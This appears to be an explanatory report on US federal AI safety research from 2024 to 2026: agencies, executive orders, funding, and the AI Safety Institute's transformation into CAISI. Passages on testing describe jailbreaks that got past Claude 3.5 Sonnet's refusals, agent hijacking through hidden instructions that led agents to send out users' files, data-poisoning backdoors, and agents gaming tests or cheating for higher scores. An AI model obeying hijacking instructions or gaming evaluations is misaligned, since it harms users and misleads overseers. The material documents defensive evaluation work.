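# United States federal AI safety research priorities, 2024 to 2026

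## How Washington sets and pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. The companies that build these systems do much of the research. The United States government also pays universities and companies to work on problems it considers neglected, tests models itself, and occasionally publishes documents listing the research it wants. Between 2024 and 2026, officials under two presidents wrote, rewrote and partly abandoned several of these documents.

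No single agency runs federal AI safety research, and no central fund pays for it. Federal research in general works this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Each agency mostly pays for research that serves its own mission, and budget officials add up the agencies' figures to get a federal total. The president's request for fiscal year 2026 included about $181 billion for research and development, of which 62 percent was for the Defense Department, 9 percent for the Energy Department and 2 percent for the National Science Foundation. AI safety is a small part of each agency's share.

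### The agencies and what they can buy

- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research plans across the government, among them the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which assigns AI tasks to federal agencies. It has about $8 million a year and 33 staff positions, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, so it can steer research but buy hardly any.
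- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, largely with its own scientists. It houses the government's centre for testing advanced AI models, which began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took a third name in autumn 2026.
- The National Science Foundation (NSF), an independent agency, pays for basic research and education, chiefly through grants to universities. In fiscal year 2024 it was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information science.
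- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays outside teams to attempt risky technical advances for the military, in programmes with a fixed end. It looks for problems that companies leave alone because, as DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) puts the case for one such programme, they promise no immediate commercial return.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does much the same for the intelligence agencies, buying multi-year research from universities and companies. Its best-known AI safety work concerns trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when a chosen trigger is present.
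- The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, and runs three of the world's fastest supercomputers. It can pay for work that few universities could take on, such as classified research and experiments that need very large amounts of computing.

### Executive orders 14110 and 14179

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a written instruction to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) opens with eight principles, the first of which is that AI "must be safe and secure", and assigns tasks across most of the government.

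Several of those tasks were research. Biden gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing models, including for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. He also told NIST to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, starting with cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether a model's outputs might pose nuclear, chemical, biological or infrastructure threats, and was to carry out the plan as far as its funding allowed. Separately, the order required companies training the most powerful models to report their test results to the government.

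President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he issued a replacement, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to have agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

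The new administration therefore had to review the old work, and anything that nobody judged an obstacle could continue. The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation, as Fortune (2025) noted that February in an article about expected layoffs at NIST.

### From a priority to a laboratory

Neither order provided any funding. Both contain the same sentence making implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations", which Congress approves through a slower process.

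Each agency drafts its own research budget. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget staff, revises and approves it, and the president sends the combined request to Congress. The request is due on the first Monday in February, though it often arrives late, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Federal Science Budget Tracker*. House and Senate subcommittees then write the spending bills. One pair of subcommittees handles both NIST and NSF, another handles defence, and a third handles the Energy Department. The fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal year 2026 began in October 2025.

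Congress usually authorizes and appropriates money in separate laws. An authorization permits an agency to run a programme and sets how much Congress may provide for it. An appropriation provides the money. The amounts can differ widely. For fiscal year 2026, an earlier Congress had authorized $17.8 billion for NSF. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, put this at $13.9 billion more than the president's request, which was therefore about $3.9 billion. Congress appropriated roughly $8.8 billion.

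Once an agency has an appropriation, it announces what it wants, reviews proposals and signs awards. A grant funds researchers to pursue a question they have largely framed themselves. A contract buys specified work, and a cooperative agreement is a grant in which agency staff take a substantial part. Defence agencies can also use "other transactions", which are exempt from many of the ordinary purchasing rules. For AI Forge, its joint programme with NSF and CAISI, DARPA described university-led projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. Researchers funded through these kinds of awards deliver papers, software, data sets or testing methods.

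The most common failure in federal AI safety research is assigning agencies work without funding it. Axios (2024) reported in January that agencies already short of staff and funds faced dozens of deadlines under Biden's AI executive order. NIST received $10 million that fiscal year to establish the AI Safety Institute while its overall budget fell by more than 10 percent, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation arguing for more money. In May, FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024) reported from a House hearing that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had been "cutting to the bone".

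For fiscal year 2025, NIST (2024) requested $975 million for its main research account, including an increase of $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. Congress provided $857.2 million, the same amount NIST's laboratory programmes had received the year before, when the account also included $222.8 million for community projects. NIST could still move money among its laboratories, so AI work may have gained funding, but any gain came at the expense of other research.

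This problem continued under the new president. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, put the centre's funding in fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million and the cost of doing everything the Action Plan recommended for it at $84 million or more. It estimated the larger figure from staffing at comparable organisations, and a less ambitious reading of the same tasks lowered it to $26 million. The plan's recommendations are also not legally binding, so an agency that lacks the money can leave them undone. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations and found that agencies had made more progress on those that only required issuing a document than on those that needed appropriations or the consent of companies and foreign governments.

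When Congress misses the October deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies open. In its edition for fiscal year 2025, the Congressional Research Service warns that such measures can delay or cancel planned research. In April 2026, after Congress had voted that year's appropriations, the Service listed reported grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts among the reasons it was unclear how agencies would spend them.

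Congress can also keep funding research that a president wants to cut. For fiscal year 2026, it gave each of the five largest research agencies more than the White House had requested. The White House proposed cuts again for fiscal year 2027 (ASME, *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, 2026), and in April a House subcommittee proposed smaller ones (Rock-Torcivia, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*, 2026).

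### Four kinds of research

The AI Action Plan named three research areas, and DARPA later defined them in its guide to AI Forge. The plan covered evaluation under a separate heading.

Interpretability research tries to make a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. Suppose a model labels a satellite photograph "military convoy". Researchers can fairly easily show that long shadows tend to go with that label, but DARPA wants evidence that the shadows cause it. To test this, a researcher would find the part of the network that responds to shadows, switch it off and see whether the label changes. When researchers can't see inside a model, they vary the inputs and work backwards from a record of what the system did.

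DARPA uses "AI control" to mean techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. For example, operators might let an agent (a model that acts by itself through software tools) read and sort the files in an archive, while a program outside the model blocks every deletion until a person approves it. Many researchers outside government use the term more narrowly, for safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its operators. DARPA includes such safeguards, since it asks for sealed test environments designed on the assumption that the agent may be untrustworthy. But its usage also covers much more, such as models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure.

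Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone deliberately attacks it. For example, an attacker might send an email assistant a message with a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. A robust assistant would summarise the message without forwarding anything. Attackers can also tamper with the training data, and DARPA warns that a very small number of doctored files may be enough to create a backdoor, or trojan.

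Evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. For example, a tester might give a model fifty programs with known security holes and count how many it breaks into. Interpreting the count is harder. DARPA concedes that today's benchmarks do not credibly predict how agents perform in real use, and that a capable agent may game a test once it detects one. The problem affects the other areas too, because a researcher who says a model has become more controllable needs a way to show it. Each of the three lists of challenges in the AI Forge guide ends with one about evaluation or measurement.

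### Safety, security, trustworthiness, standards

Federal documents use these four words for heavily overlapping work. "Trustworthy" is the broadest term in NIST's *AI Fact Sheet* (2024), covering systems that are reliable, safe, secure, transparent, interpretable, protective of privacy and fair. Biden's order paired "safe" with "secure" and put the testing for biological and cyber dangers under both. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name in June 2025, he told the renamed centre to evaluate models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). Biden's order had also asked for much of this testing, although the label had changed from safety to standards and national security.

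Some changes in wording also change what the work covers. The Action Plan recommends that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI. This would remove those subjects from the guide. The safest way to tell whether a change goes beyond wording is to compare the tasks that officials assigned before and after it, and to give little weight to titles.

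The newest label, "Super Intelligence" or SI, is the least informative. It has been the administration's term for all AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026. On the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* site, it covers both literacy lessons for schoolchildren and the most advanced models.

### Main documents to December 2026

- May 2023: The White House updates the National AI R and D Strategic Plan, with AI safety among its priorities, as summarised by AGORA's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023).
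- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- May 2024: The AI Safety Institute publishes its strategic vision.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179.
- 29 April 2025: The government asks for public comment on a new National AI R and D Strategic Plan.
- June 2025: Lutnick turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
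- 24 November 2025: Trump orders the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI.
- January 2026: Congress completes the fiscal year 2026 appropriations for the main research agencies.
- April 2026: The fiscal year 2027 request proposes $27 million for CAISI and less than half of NIST's previous total.
- 1 June 2026: DARPA announces the AI Forge research agenda.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order on advanced AI innovation and security, which Senator Budd's office (2026) cites in a letter about CAISI.
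- 29 September 2026: Trump makes "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI.
- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name that GovSignals gives on its AI Forge site.

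## What the AI Safety Institute set out to study in 2024

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, soon after Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (NIST, 2024). The institute's staff had few established methods to use, because researchers had not agreed on how to measure the dangers of a general-purpose AI model. They set out their plans in a strategic vision, which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released on 21 May 2024, and did most of their work under it in the next eight months.

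### The strategic vision

The institute started from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The first is partly a business argument. "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation," the institute wrote, as quoted in Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work*. The second suits a measurement agency, since setting a sensible limit on a risk requires a way to measure it.

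The institute then named the gaps it wanted to fill. Developers had no standard metrics for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so two companies could both call a model safe and mean different things. Methods for testing models were immature, and few techniques for reducing the risks had been shown to work. Agencies and governments also did little to coordinate their work.

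The vision has three goals, each with its own projects:

- **Advance the science of AI safety.** The institute planned to do technical research, coordinate research elsewhere, and test advanced models for existing and emerging risks, including before their release.
- **Articulate, demonstrate and disseminate the practices of AI safety.** This meant writing guidelines that developers could follow when they evaluate a model or try to make it less dangerous.
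- **Support institutions, communities and coordination around AI safety.** The institute wanted to work with companies, civil society groups, the national laboratories and similar institutes abroad.

The AI Safety Institute set out to study risks to public safety and individual rights as well as national security. Nextgov reported that the institute wanted to check before deployment that AI systems preserved both rights and security. Its published tests were much narrower, dealing mainly with biology, hacking, software development and resistance to malicious users. The institute addressed rights chiefly in its written guidance.

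### Testing two models before release

The institute needed a developer's permission to test a model before its release. On 29 August 2024, it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Each company agreed to a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. Under the agreements, the institute would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and would suggest safety improvements together with the UK AI Safety Institute. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so the institute could not use them to demand a model or delay its release.

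The American and British institutes tested two models in autumn 2024, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 22 October) and OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December). They measured both models' skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tested Sonnet's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that staff first ran trial versions of the tests on Sonnet, using a separate set of tasks, and read the results by hand to find faults in the prompts or software that were holding the model back. They fixed those faults before running the full tests. Otherwise, they might have taken poor results caused by the setup as evidence that the model was harmless.

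Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. A program sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with its next action, such as a command to run. The program carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and repeated this until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. In the American hacking test, each model got ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public competitions, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which reduced the chance that a model had seen the answers in training.

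The table gives the main scores from NIST's two summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes also ran several earlier models on the same tasks for comparison, and the table shows the best of those models' scores.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best earlier model (Sonnet test) | o1 | Best earlier model (o1 test) |
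|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public hacking challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Small differences in these scores mean little. The upgraded Sonnet was one of the comparison models in the o1 test, so the institutes measured it twice. It solved 36 percent of the British apprentice-level tasks in the first report and 46 percent in the second. The first report used only 14 such tasks and the second 13, so one more success could raise the score by seven or eight points. On the American challenges, its score rose from 32.5 to 35 percent, a difference of one challenge out of 40.

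o1's result on the American challenges is somewhat stronger evidence of a real improvement, because o1 solved every challenge that any of the other models solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. However, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported a standard error of about eight points, nearly as large as o1's ten-point lead. On the British tests, o1 did no better than the older models. Both sets of tests may have understated o1's abilities, because the early version the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and staff had to build workarounds.

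Only the American institute published results on biology. It tested Sonnet on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, such as finding the mistake in a protocol, and compared its scores with those of PhD-level biologists. Without tools, Sonnet did significantly worse than the biologists on everything except reading data from tables. When staff gave it a programming environment with bioinformatics software, it slightly outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but the tools made no clear difference to its performance on cloning questions. Testers who withhold such tools can therefore underestimate what a model would do for a real user. The questions covered ordinary research, not weapons, so the scores are at best indirect evidence about bioterrorism.

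The clearest findings were about safeguards. When American testers sent Sonnet harmful requests directly, 98 percent of its answers scored one out of five for helpfulness. They then tried four jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, and with each one at least half of the answers scored four or five.

The British institute reused a jailbreak that its staff had tuned against the previous version of Sonnet. The new model complied with 77.8 percent of one set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 97.8 percent at least once in five tries. The jailbreak didn't make the model noticeably worse at difficult science questions, which matters because a confused model is less useful to an attacker. Another simple attack raised the rate at which a Sonnet agent carried out malicious tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 percent. The new version resisted one known attack better than the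 old version and another worse. The testers concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

The institutes warned that the results did not indicate whether either model was safe or fit for release. They had tested only briefly, on a narrow set of tasks, and had spent much less per task than a human expert would have cost. A user with more time and money might therefore get more out of the models. The version of o1 they tested also lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. Both companies received the findings before releasing their models, but the institutes published them about four weeks after Sonnet came out and two weeks after o1 did.

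These scores are now out of date. Epoch AI's *o1* ranks that model first of the 86 models Epoch tracked at the time of its release, and 124th of the 248 on its current list. The testing methods have lasted better than the scores, particularly the use of agents with tools and direct attacks on safeguards.

### Agent hijacking

In January 2025 the institute published a study of a different weakness, agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, as in the earlier example of the email assistant. The user has done nothing wrong and may never find out. Agents are vulnerable because developers usually give them trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream of text, and a model cannot reliably tell the two apart.

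The study, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, is now online under the institute's later name, CAISI. Staff tested agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then one of the better models at resisting hijacking. They used AgentDojo, free software from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent comes across a hidden malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

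Staff first repaired faults in AgentDojo and added more serious malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted website, sending all of a user's files to a stranger, and emailing fake links to everyone the user was due to meet. They often got the agent to do all three.

The institute also wanted to know whether the model would resist attacks written specifically for it. Working with the UK institute, it developed new attacks on some of the simulated office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best existing attack had succeeded 11 percent of the time, and the best new one succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's system. A high score against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is secure.

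Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57 percent for one attempt to 80 percent when staff tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had an independent 57 percent chance of working on each attempt, almost all of them would have worked at least once in 25 attempts. About a fifth never did, which suggests that the agent consistently resisted some attacks, while others succeeded by chance over repeated attempts. The average also hid large differences in harm, since stealing files worked less often than sending a harmless email but would do far more damage.

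The problem persisted in later models. In March 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reported on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI's own account of the contest, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, added that attacks which worked on the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Testers may therefore learn most from attacking the most resistant models.

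### Guidance on misuse

The institute's main work on its second goal was a set of voluntary guidelines called NIST AI 800-1. *Intersections of AI Work at NIST* (Locascio, 2024) describes it as one of five products that NIST delivered in response to Biden's order. Another was Dioptra, free software for testing how models respond to attacks.

The institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a longer draft in January 2025. Biden's executive order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The January draft covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents. Its examples include helping someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon or break into computers, and producing sexual images of children or of real adults without their consent.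 The examples about sexual images are the closest the institute's main technical work in this period came to addressing individual rights.

"Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models" sets out seven objectives for developers. A developer should identify how people might misuse a planned model, decide in advance how to manage the risk, and protect the model from theft where necessary. It should measure the risk and reduce it before deployment, then watch for misuse after release and respond to it. It should also disclose how it has done all this. For example, the developer of a model that might be good at hacking could decide before training finishes which test results would delay the release.

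Developers are to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. A model that explains a dangerous procedure anyone can find in a library adds little risk. The baseline is open to argument, though. A developer that compares its model with rivals already on the market will find a smaller marginal risk than one that compares it with a search engine.

The institute acknowledged that the science was immature. It warned that a low-cost benchmark can make a model look dangerous when a more realistic test would not. Realistic tests are also difficult, because nobody can ethically try to make a real weapon and the experts who understand such weapons often can't share what they know. The institute also described existing safeguards as brittle, which is consistent with what its own testers had found in Sonnet.

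NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. In response, the institute added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It also adapted the advice for developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The second draft was open for comment until 15 March 2025, nearly eight weeks into Trump's second term.

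### The National Security Memorandum and TRAINS

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, a presidential directive that gave the institute formal duties in national security. It became the main point of contact for companies willing to have the government test their models before release. Locascio listed its other tasks a few days later:

- Test at least two frontier models before their release, within 180 days.
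- Publish detailed guidance for developers on testing models and managing their risks, within 180 days.
- Develop or recommend benchmarks for abilities that bear on public safety or national security, within 180 days.
- Coordinate with other agencies on classified tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and on plans for cyber tests.
- Send the president's national security adviser a first annual report, within 270 days.

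The required testing included biosecurity (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). Fenwick's *White House Issues Memorandum on Fostering the Safety, Security and Trustworthiness* says the benchmarks were also to cover general skills, including science, mathematics, coding and reasoning. Biden assigned nuclear risks to the Energy Department. Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that other agencies could still run their own tests, and that the institute was not responsible for AI that the government itself used for national security.

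Both deadlines fell after the change of government, the 180-day one in April 2025 and the 270-day one in July, a month after the institute was renamed and lost part of its remit. Anthropic had released the upgraded Sonnet two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so only one of the two published tests, the one of o1, could have taken place under it.

The institute had experts in measurement, but much of the government's knowledge of weapons and hacking was in other agencies. To combine this expertise, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce on 20 November 2024. The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined, including the Pacific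 Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024). The institute chaired the taskforce. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the group's subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

In the o1 test, for example, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' hacking attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were, which an automatic score can't measure. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and Homeland Security helped with the biology.

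### The consortium and the International Network

The institute worked with people outside government through a research consortium, whose members it announced in February 2024. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined. They were to help develop guidelines and ways of testing AI. The consortium also gave NIST a regular channel to the developers and researchers who would have to use those guidelines and tests.

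Raimondo announced an international network of similar institutes alongside the strategic vision. It would build on existing cooperation with the UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where its members agreed on the qualities of a good risk assessment. DataGuidance, a legal information service, lists six, including transparency and reproducibility.

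Members and private funders also pledged more than $11 million for research, according to ANSI's *US Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). Much of it was for synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) and ways to detect it and limit its harm. South Korea and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) pledged nearly all of the total. South Korea promised $7.2 million over four years, as the software trade association SIIA reported, and USAID promised $3.8 million for one year. The USAID money was for work in partner countries, and the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

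The network had already tried a joint test in October and November 2024, when American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They knew two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. NIST said they wanted to learn how several governments could run one test together, which is necessary if one country is to accept another's results.

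In December 2025, the network's members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They use it to compare and improve their methods for testing advanced models.

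## How the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, six months before the international network also dropped "safety" from its name. By then, the institute's first director had left, and NIST had prepared for large layoffs and reportedly rewritten the agreement that outside researchers sign to work with the institute.

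### Departures and threatened layoffs

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on 5 February 2025, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She had overseen the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The following week, the institute's staff did not attend an international AI summit in Paris.

On 19 February 2025, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff in two branches of Chips for America, the government's semiconductor programme. Axios described the institute as "gutted". Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, warned in Fortune that the savings would be trivial and the harm to national security immense.

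The dismissals that followed were much smaller. On 3 March, NIST let go 73 probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little job protection. Axios (2025) reported that 42 of them worked in the semiconductor offices and that none of the 73 were technical staff. The round therefore probably spared the people who tested models, although the count leaves out anyone who resigned.

### The partner agreement of March 2025

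Each member of the institute's research consortium signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that sets out what the member and NIST will contribute. NIST sent members a revised version in early March, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. Wired reported on the new wording, but the details here come from later articles, some of which cite Wired.

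NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected members to bring. The previous agreement had encouraged members to find and correct discriminatory behaviour in models, particularly related to gender, race, age and economic inequality. The new agreement also dropped a reference to tools for tracking misinformation, according to B&T, an Australian trade magazine. NIST instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness" (quoted in Smith, 2025, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*).

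The accounts differ on how far this went. Biometric Update describes an order to remove the three terms from researchers' objectives, while Smith and B&T describe a change to a list of skills. If the second description is right, a member could still study fairness, but NIST had stopped asking for it. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that the instruction to remove ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

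The new phrase echoes Executive Order 14179, in which Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that fairness research is largely about whether a product works. She and her colleagues had tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English, and its answers showed 9 percent lower comprehension and 15 percent more condescension when people wrote in varieties other than standard American or British English. A company would want to know about such a gap whatever its politics, and measuring it is ordinary work for NIST.

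However, some fairness research involves a choice of values. In another study that Smith describes, women appeared in only 16 percent of the images that models produced of financial analysts, though they make up 43.9 percent of American analysts. Testers can measure that gap, but deciding whether an image generator should match today's workforce or show equal numbers of men and women takes a value judgement. The administration's objection is stronger against that kind of judgement than against the test of comprehension.

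### The June 2025 remit

Officials apparently chose the final name late. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that kept the word "safety". It also reported that a draft press release gave the centre largely the same responsibilities as the institute. Five days later, Lutnick announced the final name in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

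Lutnick said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's guidelines were voluntary, and it had never had the power to limit anyone. In the same statement, he promised that AI systems would remain secure by "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, called the language "somewhat contradictory".

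The centre stayed inside NIST as the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models, a role it already had under Biden's National Security Memorandum. Lutnick gave it six tasks:

- Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. NIST has since begun work on "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it plans to hand to the private organisations that write the final ones.
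- Sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- Assess what American and adversary AI systems can do, how widely people are adopting foreign systems, and which countries are ahead.
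- Look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors.
- Develop and run tests with other agencies, among them the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.
- Represent American interests abroad, by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping the United States dominate international AI standards.

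The agreements with companies became more detailed. By March 2026 the centre had memorandums with three frontier developers, according to NIST (2026) slides for its outside advisory committee. The memorandums let staff use models before and after release and share their results confidentially. The developers also waived their terms of service, which would otherwise forbid staff to jailbreak a model. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan.

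The word "demonstrable" could exclude many risks. Testers can demonstrate that a model breaks into a computer, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance that a future model might escape its operators' control. Lutnick's three examples all concern people misusing a model or attacking with it. The words "such as" left room for other subjects, though, and by March 2026 staff had published research on how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores, which is a fault in the agents' own behaviour.

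The center's remit stayed the same when its name changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the same six tasks almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Five focus areas in March 2026

On 27 March 2026, NIST presented the centre's priorities to the advisory committee, naming Andrew Kane, the centre's chief of staff, as its representative. There were five:

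- Support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the American economy.
- Shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI.
- Track strategic competition between the United States and China on AI.
- Support the secure deployment of American AI.
- Protect American AI from adversaries.

The first three areas are about adoption and competition. To help with adoption, the centre and the White House science office planned online discussions of the obstacles to using AI in healthcare, finance and education. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from December 2025, also lists studies of how much AI raises productivity. The last two are closer to the institute's earlier work. They probably include the centre's planned guidelines on agent security and on preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's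 model.

None of the five focus areas mentions testing, although several slides describe the centre's tests. The table compares the 2024 goals, the June 2025 remit and the focus areas. Entries in brackets come from the institute's other work or other parts of the March 2026 presentation.

| Subject | May 2024 goals | June 2025 remit | March 2026 focus areas | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Test for existing and emerging risks, including before release | Test for "demonstrable" national security risks | Not named (tests of hacking, chemistry, biology, agents and general skills continue) | Narrowed |
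| Guidance for developers | Guidelines on evaluating models and reducing their dangers | Guidelines on security; help with voluntary standards | Secure deployment | Narrowed |
| Agreements with companies | Work with companies | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Not named (three developers have memorandums) | Kept |
| Work with other agencies | Coordinate research and work with national laboratories | Develop and run tests with security agencies | Not named (the centre still chairs the TRAINS taskforce) | Kept |
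| Cooperation with foreign institutes | Build an international network | Not named | Not named (an agreement with the UK institute continues) | Narrowed |
| Opposing foreign regulation | None | Guard against burdensome foreign rules | Shape the international environment for American AI | Added |
| Assessing foreign systems | None | Study adversaries' capabilities, backdoors and influence | Track competition with China | Added |
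| Promoting adoption | An expected result of safety | Not a task, though Lutnick promised to "enhance U.S. innovation" | Support adoption across the economy | Added |
| Protecting American AI | Not a goal (the misuse guidelines covered theft of models) | Improve the security of AI systems | Protect American AI from adversaries | Added |
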